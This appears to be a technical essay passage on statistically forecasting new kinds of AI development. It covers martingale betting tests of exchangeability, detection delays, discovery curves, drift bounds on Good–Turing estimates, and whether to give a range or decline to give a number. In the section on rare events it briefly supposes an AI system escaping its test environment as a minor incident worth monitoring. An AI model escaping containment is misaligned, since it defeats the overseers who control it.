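A forecaster who repeats an ordinary significance test after every new model will eventually get a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one. Tests based on betting avoid this problem. The forecaster starts with one unit of money and bets on each new draw at odds that would be fair if the draws were exchangeable. Under exchangeability, her capital is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often she checks.

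The record test can be turned into a bet. Before Epoch AI scores the nth model, a bettor stakes some money on that model taking the lead, and a win pays n times the stake. Suppose she starts with the sixth model and always bets as if each model has a one in five chance of taking the lead. If that chance is correct, she should have 20 times her starting capital by about the 31st model. Epoch AI's table shows at least 38 scored models a year, so this would take ten months or less (own calculations).

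Vladimir Vovk and his co-authors developed this idea into *conformal test martingales*. Their method ranks each new draw among all the draws so far by some measure of strangeness, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely whatever the earlier ranks were, so one can bet on the ranks at known odds.

The shuffled slips can test whether new kinds appear too often if a draw counts as strange when it has no match. Suppose the invented record has 100 draws, with 8 kinds seen once, and the next draw shows a new kind. Now 9 of the 101 slips are unmatched. If every slip was equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one is unmatched is 9/101, or 8.9%. A person who bets at such odds that the last slip will be unmatched makes money when this happens more often than the odds imply (own derivation).

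The bettor has to ignore everything except the ranks. If she also saw the scores, she might notice that the current leader's score was extremely high. The chance of beating it would then be much lower than 1/n, and the odds would no longer be fair.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) showed in *Testing exchangeability* how much this restriction matters. They considered a bettor who sees the full record of a sequence of coin tosses. For her profit to be evidence against exchangeability, her bets must not be favourable under any exchangeable distribution. They proved that her capital can then never rise above its starting value, so her test cannot detect any failure of exchangeability.

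A permitted bet must not be favourable under any exchangeable distribution, and these distributions include independent tosses of a coin with any bias. Suppose a bet on the next toss gains a if it lands heads and b if it lands tails. If the coin almost always lands heads, the bet is favourable unless a is zero or less, and if it almost always lands tails, the bet is favourable unless b is zero or less. So no permitted bet can make money on either outcome, whatever the record looks like (own derivation).

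Ramdas and colleagues get around this by giving up the single betting strategy. They compare how well a rival theory predicted the record with how well the best-fitting coin of fixed bias would have done:

$$E_t=\frac{\text{probability of the record under the rival theory}}{\max_p\; p^{\,n_1}(1-p)^{\,n_0}}.$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of heads and tails. The rival theory has to predict each toss before it happens, but the coin's bias is chosen afterwards, which favours exchangeability. This quantity is not a martingale, but the chance that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 1 in 20 if the tosses are exchangeable.

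Their rival is a mixture of all two-state Markov chains, and they prove that the test will eventually detect any such chain that is not exchangeable. On the alternating record, the ratio passes 20 at the tenth toss and reaches about 17,000 at the twentieth (own calculations).

No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence of coin tosses in which the first coin has one bias and all the others have another. The sequence isn't exchangeable, but the only evidence of this is a single toss, so nobody could reliably tell. A forecaster who fears one exceptional development in AI faces a similar problem.

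The rival theory can be any method that makes its predictions in advance, including a machine-learning model that looks for patterns as the record grows. A poor choice does not cause more false alarms, but it may never detect a failure of exchangeability. The subjectivist's difficulty remains in a milder form, because the forecaster still has to choose a rival but can choose one that learns.

### How many draws a doubling takes to detect

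Suppose the novelty probability has long been 5% and then doubles to 10%. Under exchangeability, the expected probability of novelty cannot rise from one draw to the next, so a forecaster would want to notice this failure. To make the test as fast as possible, assume she knows both values and begins testing exactly when the change happens. We can treat the probability as constant on each side of the change, as long as the stretch of draws we consider is short compared with the record.

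Each draw that shows a new kind multiplies the odds in favour of the change by 0.10/0.05, or 2. Each draw that shows an old kind multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. After the change, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

$$0.1\ln 2+0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 0.0207$$

per draw. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 145 draws on average (own calculation). The true figure is slightly higher because the odds usually jump past 20 instead of landing on it. This is the sequential test of the statistician Abraham Wald, and, as Ramdas and colleagues note, no test with the same protection against false alarms is faster on average, apart from that overshoot.

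The delay varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 130 draws. During the delay, a forecaster who relies on the old value expects about 7 new kinds in 145 draws, but 14 or 15 appear.

Less favourable assumptions lengthen the delay (own calculations):

- If she starts the test 100 draws before the change, those draws count as evidence against a change, and she needs about 80 more draws to make up for them.
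- If she has to learn the new value from the draws, the average rises to about 270.
- If one in ten of her labels is wrong, so that some old kinds pass for new and the reverse, it rises to about 485. The language models that labelled papers on recurrent networks made errors at least this often.

She also needs a long record from before the change. If she had only 100 earlier draws and no other knowledge of the old value, even an unlimited number of later draws would typically raise the odds to only about 5 to 1. She would know the new value very precisely, but would still have only those 100 draws for estimating the old one. To reach 20 to 1, she would need about 180 draws from before the change (own calculations).

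She could act on weaker evidence. Reaching odds of 3 to 1 takes about 53 draws on average, but the chance of a false alarm may then be as high as one in three (own calculation). Acting at that point could be worthwhile if the response takes little effort, such as looking more closely at recent papers, and unwise if it means halting a research programme.

### From draws to months and years

How long 145 draws take depends entirely on what counts as one. The table uses rates from the AI records already discussed (own calculations).

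| One draw is | Draws per year | Time for 145 draws |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence-modelling paper | 2,400 | 3 weeks |
| A model scored by Epoch AI | 38 | 3.8 years |
| A model that takes the lead | 7.3 | 20 years |
| A year of research | 1 | 145 years |
| A change of regime, at three in 70 years | 0.04 | 3,400 years |

The figure for scored models is an upper limit, since it assumes 60 models and the table may contain more. The figure for papers is too optimistic, because papers that follow up the same result are not independent evidence, and it can take years to see whether a technique was new or only had a new name. Still, a forecaster who wants early warning should count something that happens often.

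The change she detects also has to be relevant to her question. She could detect within weeks that papers are introducing new techniques twice as often, but most of those techniques will never matter outside a few laboratories. If she wants to know about new kinds of leading model, she gets about seven relevant draws a year, so the test would take two decades, and the field will almost certainly have changed again by then.

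The speed-up in AI capabilities gives some idea of how long it can take to notice a break. Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, but twenty months later the evidence for it was still only 5.7 to 1. Someone might have made a good case for the change sooner. However, this example used a continuous score, which carries more information per model than a label of "new" or "old", so a break in such labels could take longer to notice.

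### Rare events

For rare events, we can measure the delay in noticing a change by counting occurrences. Suppose an event has a small probability p per draw, and this doubles. The logarithm of the odds that it has doubled rather than stayed the same then grows by an average of about p(2 ln 2 − 1), or 0.39p, per draw. Starting from even odds, it takes about 7.8/p draws to reach 20 to 1, and the event happens about 15 times in those draws, however rare it is (own derivation). If the probability rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the change takes about 7,800 draws to detect.

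Larger changes can be detected sooner. After a tenfold rise, about two occurrences are needed on average to reach 20 to 1. A single occurrence is enough on average only if the probability has risen more than fiftyfold (own calculations). The forecaster is therefore likely to notice a drastic change after the first or second event, but a doubling could go undetected for as long as anyone keeps records.

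A forecaster can revise her estimate as events accumulate, which is tolerable if they do little harm. This is useless for Bostrom's black ball, because even one occurrence is too many. A record without events is also weak evidence that the probability hasn't risen. If the old probability was 1 in 1,000 and she sees no event in 100 draws, the odds that the probability has not doubled rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (own calculation).

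She might instead monitor a more common event that she expects to change along with the rare one, such as an AI system escaping its test environment but doing little damage. If these incidents happen often enough, they could give her a warning within months. But she would have to assume that the chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of minor incidents, and she cannot test that assumption on a record that contains no catastrophe.

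## What can still be estimated once exchangeability is dropped?

A forecaster who drops exchangeability needs another assumption to connect past draws to future ones. We have already discussed shuffling the record one stretch at a time, treating it as a Markov sequence, and adding a chance of a new regime. Statisticians have developed several other options, which differ in whether they allow for a trend, feedback from earlier discoveries, and a regime that nobody has seen.

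### The same forecast for every future draw

Exchangeability requires every future draw to have the same distribution, given the past. A sequence that meets this requirement, whether or not it is also stationary, is *conditionally identically distributed*. A forecaster who makes this assumption can revise her probabilities after every draw, but at any moment she must give the next draw and the thousandth draw from now the same chance of being of a particular kind.

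Bassetti, Crimaldi and Leisen (2008), in *Conditionally identically distributed species sampling sequences*, build such sequences from a variant of De Morgan's urn. Instead of adding one ball after each draw, they add a random weight Y, so that some draws influence the future more than others. The novelty probability after N draws is then

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+Y_1+\dots+Y_N},$$

and a known kind has a probability proportional to the total weight of its draws. If every weight is 1, this is the one-parameter rule again.

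Suppose that θ = 1, the first draw has weight 1 and the second has weight 3. The pattern A, B, B then has probability 1/2 × 3/5, or 30%, while A, A, B and A, B, A each have probability 10%, so the draws are not exchangeable. But given only that the first draw is A, the second and third draws each have a 50% chance of being A (own calculations).

Counting can still estimate a kind's long-run share in such a sequence. Bassetti and colleagues show that the kind's share of the record and the forecaster's probability for it approach the same limit, as they do under exchangeability. Berti and colleagues show that later stretches of the sequence get closer and closer to being exchangeable. However, unequal weights make the record less informative. If the weights all come from one distribution, with a standard deviation c times their mean, N draws give about as much information about a kind's long-run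 share as N/(1 + c²) exchangeable draws would (own derivation from a limit theorem of Bassetti and colleagues). With c = 3, 1,000 papers are about as informative as 100 exchangeable ones.

The assumption allows a kind's share to change, but only in ways nobody could foresee. The forecaster's probability for each kind is a martingale, so she can never expect it to rise or fall. Someone who already thinks a method is falling out of use, as recurrent networks were after 2016, can't make this assumption.

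Like exchangeability, the assumption rules out any expected rise in the chance that a draw is new, so it doesn't help someone who expects discovery to speed up. Given the record so far, the next draw and the one after it have the same chance of differing from everything in the record. To be new, the later draw must also differ from the draw in between, so its chance of being new is no higher (own derivation).

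The condition allows feedback only if a draw's weight in the urn does not depend on what the draw showed. In research, however, a new method often attracts more attention than another use of an old one. If θ = 1, a kind's first appearance has weight 3 and each repeat has weight 1, then after the first draw shows an A, the chance of an A is 75% on the second draw and 71% on the third, which breaks the condition (own calculation).

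Berti and colleagues also give an example with a change point, where the draws are exchangeable up to a certain time and follow a different rule afterwards. But the earlier draws must determine when the change comes, as in a clinical trial where it might come once doctors have recorded a fixed number of survival times. Earlier AI developments don't determine when a new research regime begins in this way.

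Another of their examples is exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method in which each observation counts for a little less than the one after it. The method adapts quickly to changes among known kinds but is close to useless for estimating the chance of a new one. With a weight of 1% on the latest draw, the novelty probability after N draws is 0.99 to the power N, which is 37% after 100 draws and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A forecaster who takes the rule literally expects to see 100 kinds in total, however long the record becomes. She must also believe that a single kind will eventually take over completely. The forecast probability of each kind is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge, and because every draw moves it 1% of the way towards 0 or 1, it can converge only to one of those two values (own derivations).

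Fortini and Petrone show that some fast prediction algorithms in data science amount to Bayesian learning rules that assume exchangeability only in the long run, which makes it possible to quantify the uncertainty in their predictions. This approach suits a process that is becoming stable, but AI research shows little sign of doing so.

### Modelling the chance of discovery directly

A forecaster who cares only about novelty can ignore which kinds have appeared and record a 1 for each draw that shows a new kind and a 0 for each draw that doesn't. These numbers are *discovery indicators*, and their running total is the number of kinds seen so far. Zito, Rigon and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries*, treat the indicators as independent and fit a curve to the chance of a 1. Their main curve is a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of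 the odds. If π is the chance that draw N + 1 is new, then

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log N+\beta_2 N.$$

Setting β₁ to −1 and β₂ to 0 gives the one-parameter rule, with θ = exp(β₀). Other values make the rate of discovery fall faster or more slowly, and a negative β₂ guarantees that the number of kinds is finite. The draws behind the indicators need not be exchangeable, so the fitted coefficients can depend on the order of the record. Zito and colleagues say the order makes little practical difference in their application.

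They tested the model on fungal DNA from air and soil in five Finnish cities. The 166 samples they analysed contained an average of 111,980 DNA sequences from 1,184 species. They fitted three versions of the curve to the first third of each sample and used them to predict how many species the whole sample contained. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the true count at each point.

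| Coefficients fitted | First tenth (used for fitting) | Half | Three quarters | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ only (one-parameter rule) | 17.06% | 3.31% | 3.76% | 2.83% |
| β₀ and β₁ | 3.37% | 4.03% | 11.25% | 20.25% |
| β₀, β₁ and β₂ | 1.55% | 1.94% | 3.50% | 5.27% |

Zito and colleagues prefer the version with all three coefficients, which fitted the first third of the data best and stayed fairly accurate after that. The one-parameter rule had by far the worst fit to the early data but the smallest error at the end. Adding β₁ alone improved the fit but made the final forecast seven times worse. So how well a curve fitted the early data was a poor guide to how well it would extrapolate.

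The errors are also larger as a share of the species still to be found, because most species appear early. If an average sample with 1,184 species followed the one-parameter rule, about 980 of them would appear in its first third, leaving about 200. An error of 2.83% of the total would then equal about a sixth of the remaining species, 5.27% would equal nearly a third, and 20.25% would exceed all of them (own calculations).

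Tests on simulated data show that no single curve is reliable for every process. In one test, all 5,000 kinds had appeared in the first third of the record. By the end, the one-parameter rule was off by about 1,778 kinds, and the version with three coefficients by only 24. When the data came from Pitman's two-parameter rule instead, the version with β₀ and β₁ was off by less than one kind, and the version with three coefficients by 44. To choose a curve well, a forecaster would need to know what sort of process produced the data.

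Extrapolating the curves in Finland was justified mostly because the laboratory kept reading DNA from the same sample, so the last sequences came from the same mixture as the first. Zito and colleagues also had 166 samples on which to learn which curve works. AI research offers neither a fixed mixture to sample from nor a comparable set of samples for choosing a curve.

The model also requires the chance of discovery to fall with every draw. A forecaster could drop this requirement and let the regression fit a rising curve, but she would have to explain why the rise should continue. The model also assumes that the indicators are independent, so one discovery never makes the next more likely. It can therefore handle a steady trend, but it handles feedback only if the overall effect happens to follow the curve, and it cannot represent a new regime.

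### Adding research effort to the curve

Zito and colleagues also let the coefficients depend on features of a site, such as whether it is in a city or in nature. An AI forecaster might similarly add a term for research effort, β₃ log E, to the curve, where E is the number of researchers or the amount of compute behind each draw. She could then ask whether discoveries have become more common because draws are larger or would have become more common anyway.

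The Finnish study used features that differ between sites but stay fixed within each one. Effort in AI changes during a single record, and it has grown fairly steadily. If E doubles every 1,000 papers, log E rises in a straight line with N, as the term β₂N does, so the data cannot separate the two coefficients. One forecaster might conclude that effort strongly promotes discovery while ideas are running out, and another that neither is true. Both conclusions would fit the record equally well, and the resulting forecasts would agree until effort stopped doubling at that rate (own derivation).

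Data from several fields where effort grew at different rates would help separate the two, provided that the same coefficients apply to all of them. The forecaster would also need to predict future effort, which depends partly on what researchers discover, as we saw with Davidson's compute forecasts.

### How wrong can an estimate be under drift?

A forecaster can bound the change instead of modelling it. Suppose the draws are independent but their distribution shifts over time. Let δ be the average total variation distance between the distribution of a past draw and that of the next one. If δ is small, the Good–Turing estimate should still be roughly right, and its accuracy can be worked out with a short argument.

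Pick any past draw i and compare it with the next draw. Ask of each whether it matches any of the other N − 1 past draws. The two chances of finding no match differ by at most the distance between the two distributions. Averaged over all past draws, the chance that draw i has no match is the expected Good–Turing estimate. For the next draw, we have left out a possible match with draw i itself. It can match only one past draw and no others, so leaving this out adds at most 1/N on average. Hence

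$$-\delta\;\le\; E\!\left[\frac{n_1}{N}\right]-P(\text{next draw is new})\;\le\;\delta+\frac1N$$

(own derivation). Apart from sampling error and the small term 1/N, the estimate is off by at most δ.

With an estimate of 5% and δ = 0.10, the novelty probability lies between 0 and 15%. A value near the upper end is realistic. If the next draw has a 10% chance of coming from an entirely new source and otherwise comes from the old distribution, its chance of being new is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5% (own calculation).

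If the distribution shifts gradually, recent draws resemble the next one more closely than old ones do. The forecaster can then count only the recent draws that have no match anywhere in the record, as she did when she grouped papers by period. The table assumes that the distance grows by 0.1 percentage points with each draw further back and that the true novelty probability is about 5%. All figures are in percentage points and ignore the small term from leaving out draw i (own calculations).

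| Recent draws counted | Largest error from drift | Typical sampling error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 400 | 20.1 | 1.1 | 21.2 |

The best choice is to use about 40 draws, but the possible error is still larger than the probability being estimated. Using more history doesn't help because the additional draws are too old.

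Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a similar bound for conformal prediction in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). Conformal prediction takes any forecasting algorithm and puts a range around its forecast that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual guarantee requires exchangeability. The new version gives each past observation a weight, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out what it guarantees:

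$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;\text{target}-\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z,Z^i).$$

Coverage is the probability that the range contains the true value. Z is the whole record with the next observation included, and Zⁱ is the same record with observation i and the next one swapped. The weights w̃ᵢ are rescaled to add up to slightly less than 1, and d_TV is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping leaves the record's distribution unchanged, so all the distances are zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. The forecaster must fix the weights in advance, so she can't try several sets and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer.

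The same amount of drift does far more harm to a novelty estimate than to a conformal range. If the weighted sum is 0.10, a 90% range is still guaranteed to contain the true value at least 80% of the time, which may be good enough. But an error of 10 percentage points in a novelty estimate of 5% can mean that the true chance is 15%, three times the estimate.

Barber and colleagues' bound doesn't require independent observations, so in principle it also covers feedback. With feedback, though, it compares whole records, and the distances between them can be very large. If the next paper builds on a method that paper i introduced, swapping the two gives a record that could not have happened, and the distance between the original and swapped records is close to 1 (own example).

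### Why the record cannot supply δ

Both bounds are mathematically sound, but the forecaster has to supply the distances. She can measure how far the distribution has already moved by comparing old draws with recent ones. But to find the distance to the next draw, she needs to know which distribution that draw comes from.

She can't learn from the record how far the next draw's probabilities are from the past ones, for the same reason that she couldn't use it to choose between forecasts for a group with no draws yet. The next draw may follow the old probabilities (a distance of 0) or come from a completely different set of kinds (a distance of 1). Any given record of N draws is equally probable in both cases (own argument).

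Past shifts are little help because there are very few large ones to learn from. If she thinks a new regime will begin at the next draw with probability h, and that the draw otherwise follows the old distribution, then δ is at most h. The drift bound therefore lets her restate her judgement about regime changes without adding new evidence for it.

The bound can still be useful. For another paper this month on a well-established method, there may be good reasons to think that δ is at most a few percentage points. She can also work out how large δ would have to be to change a decision. If the estimate is 5% and she would act differently only above 30%, only a shift of more than 25 percentage points would matter (own calculation).

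### How far ahead a record can reach

Dropping exchangeability cannot extend the range of a forecast, which is already limited when exchangeability holds. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that Good and Toulmin's formula is unbiased however far ahead it forecasts, but we saw that it becomes unstable once the forecast more than doubles the record. If we forecast for three times as many new draws as we already have, a single kind that has appeared ten times changes the forecast by 3 to the power 10, or about 59,000 kinds (own calculation).

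Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, damped the unstable terms to construct estimators that provably work for a future sample up to about log n times the size of the past one, where n is the number of draws so far. They also proved that no estimator works beyond this range in general.

The logarithm grows very slowly, from 4.6 for a record of 100 draws to 13.8 for a record of a million, so ten thousand times as much data only triples the range, measured in multiples of the record (own calculation). These figures are a rough guide because the theorem gives the range only up to a constant factor.

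The number of draws needed for a given accuracy also rises well before the limit is reached. Let n be the size of the past sample and r the size of the future sample divided by n. According to *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), once r is above 1, the best possible squared error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−2/(r + 1)), apart from logarithmic factors. To halve the typical error, a forecaster needs 2^(r + 1) times as many draws, which is 4 times as many when r is 1, 16 times when r is 3 and about 1,000 times when r is 9 (own calculations).

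A horizon measured in draws covers fewer years the faster a field produces papers, so for AI it can be short. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' collection has 23,567 papers on sequence modelling, and the logarithm of that number is about 10. With the unknown constant set to 1, a forecast could therefore cover about 10 times as many new papers as the collection now holds. If the collection doubled every year, it would reach that limit in three and a half years, while Good and Toulmin's original formula would reach only one year ahead (own calculations).

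A forecaster who drops exchangeability must still allow for exchangeable sequences, so a method that had to work for the wider class would face at least the same limit (own argument). The logistic curve, like Pitman's rule, gives numbers for any horizon, but beyond this range the numbers depend much more on the formula than on the data. The Finnish forecasts looked ahead by twice the length of the fitted record, and the choice of curve already changed the error from 3% to 20%.

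### Odds among the known kinds

A forecaster who can't say how likely a new kind of development is may still be able to compare the known kinds. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the next system will use method A and a 40% chance that it will use method B, then realises that it might use something not on her list. If the chance of this is between 0 and 15%, and she lowers both probabilities by the same proportion to make room for it, A's probability is between 51% and 60% and B's is between 34% and 40%. The odds of A against B stay at 3 to 2 throughout that range (own calculation).

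Economists call this principle *"reverse" Bayesianism*. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed it for cases where people become aware of possibilities they had never considered. It keeps the odds among the existing possibilities unchanged when a new one is added, just as ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the odds among the remaining possibilities unchanged when others are ruled out.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, asked which rules for predicting new kinds satisfy this principle. De Morgan's rule, the one-parameter rule and Pitman's two-parameter rule all do. Under Pitman's rule, for example, the odds between two known kinds are (nᵢ − α) to (nⱼ − α), and these odds stay the same when a third kind appears because neither count changes.

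Schipper also shows that exchangeability of the groupings, the condition in Kingman's theorem, does not guarantee that the odds between known kinds stay the same when a new kind appears. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that an urn holds two kinds in equal numbers, or three kinds with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. After the draws A, B, B, she considers B about 1.5 times as likely as A to come next. If the fourth draw shows a new kind, C, she knows that the urn holds three kinds and that one of them is very common. That one is probably B, so the odds of B over A rise to 3.9 to 1 (own calculation).

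A non-exchangeable rule by the philosopher Theo Kuipers also violates the principle. It splits a fixed bonus equally among the counts of the known kinds, so each kind's share shrinks as more kinds appear. With a total bonus of 2 and two known kinds, a kind seen three times is twice as likely to appear next as a kind seen once. After a third kind appears, it is 2.2 times as likely (own calculation).

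The principle requires very little. It doesn't restrict how likely novelty is, so a trend or a burst of discoveries doesn't affect it. But Schipper points out that a person may reasonably abandon it when a discovery changes how she understands what she already knew. Discoveries in AI often do this. A new method may replace one rival but leave another unaffected, or even make it more useful.

If the Transformer had taken papers from all other approaches in proportion to their shares, its 47% share in 2022 would have reduced recurrent networks from their 43% peak to about 23%. Their actual share was 7% (own calculation from Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' figures). The principle still holds, because it applies at the moment of discovery and allows later evidence to change the odds. But the example shows that a forecaster who relies on the old odds for several years can be badly wrong. The old odds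 are more useful when she has no idea what the new kind will be, since she then has no reason to think it will reduce one known kind's share more than another's.

### Giving a range

Schipper remarks that people who know they are unaware of some possibilities face substantial uncertainty, so it might make sense to represent their beliefs as ambiguous instead of as exact probabilities. An ambiguous belief can be a range, such as "between 0 and 15%". He also mentions a model by Simon Grant and two colleagues in which newly discovered events start out ambiguous and become less so as people learn about them.

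The best argument for reporting a range is that it separates sampling error, which shrinks with more data, from the error due to drift, which does not. A forecaster who reports 5% after 100 draws and again after 10,000 seems to have learned nothing, although her sampling error has fallen to a tenth of what it was. If she reports a range that includes δ, others can see how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

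A range may also be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of L units if a new kind appears. It is worth buying if the probability of a new kind is above 1/L. If L is 5, that threshold is 20%, so someone whose range is 0 to 15% can reject the safeguard without knowing the exact probability.

But if L is 1,000, the safeguard is worth buying at all but the lowest values in the range. Whenever δ is at least as large as the estimate, the range starts at zero, where no safeguard that costs anything is worth buying. If the forecaster decided by the upper end instead, they would buy any safeguard with L above 6.7 (own calculations). The data can't determine which end to use, because that depends on how cautious the forecaster wants to be.

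The range depends on δ as much as a single estimate depends on exchangeability. If she has no good reason to choose δ = 0.10 over 0.30, a range of 0 to 15% overstates what she knows.

### Declining to give a number

For a draw from a regime that nobody has seen, the forecaster may be unable to justify any limit on δ below 1, in which case the range runs from 0 to 100%. The best argument for giving no number is that any narrower answer would come entirely from her assumptions, while readers would probably take it for a measurement. She could instead publish the counts and a conditional statement such as "5%, if the next draw comes from the same distribution as the past ones".

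The main objection is that people have to make decisions even without a numerical estimate. Suppose someone turns down a safeguard that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units from a new kind of development. Her choice makes sense only if she thinks the chance of such a development is below 0.1%, or doesn't value the loss at 1,000 units. De Finetti's bets reveal a person's probabilities in the same way.

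A statistician can reasonably refuse to say that the record supports a particular number, but someone who has to make a decision still needs a probability or some rule for acting without one. Whichever she uses, she should make clear how much of it comes from the record and how much from her own judgement.
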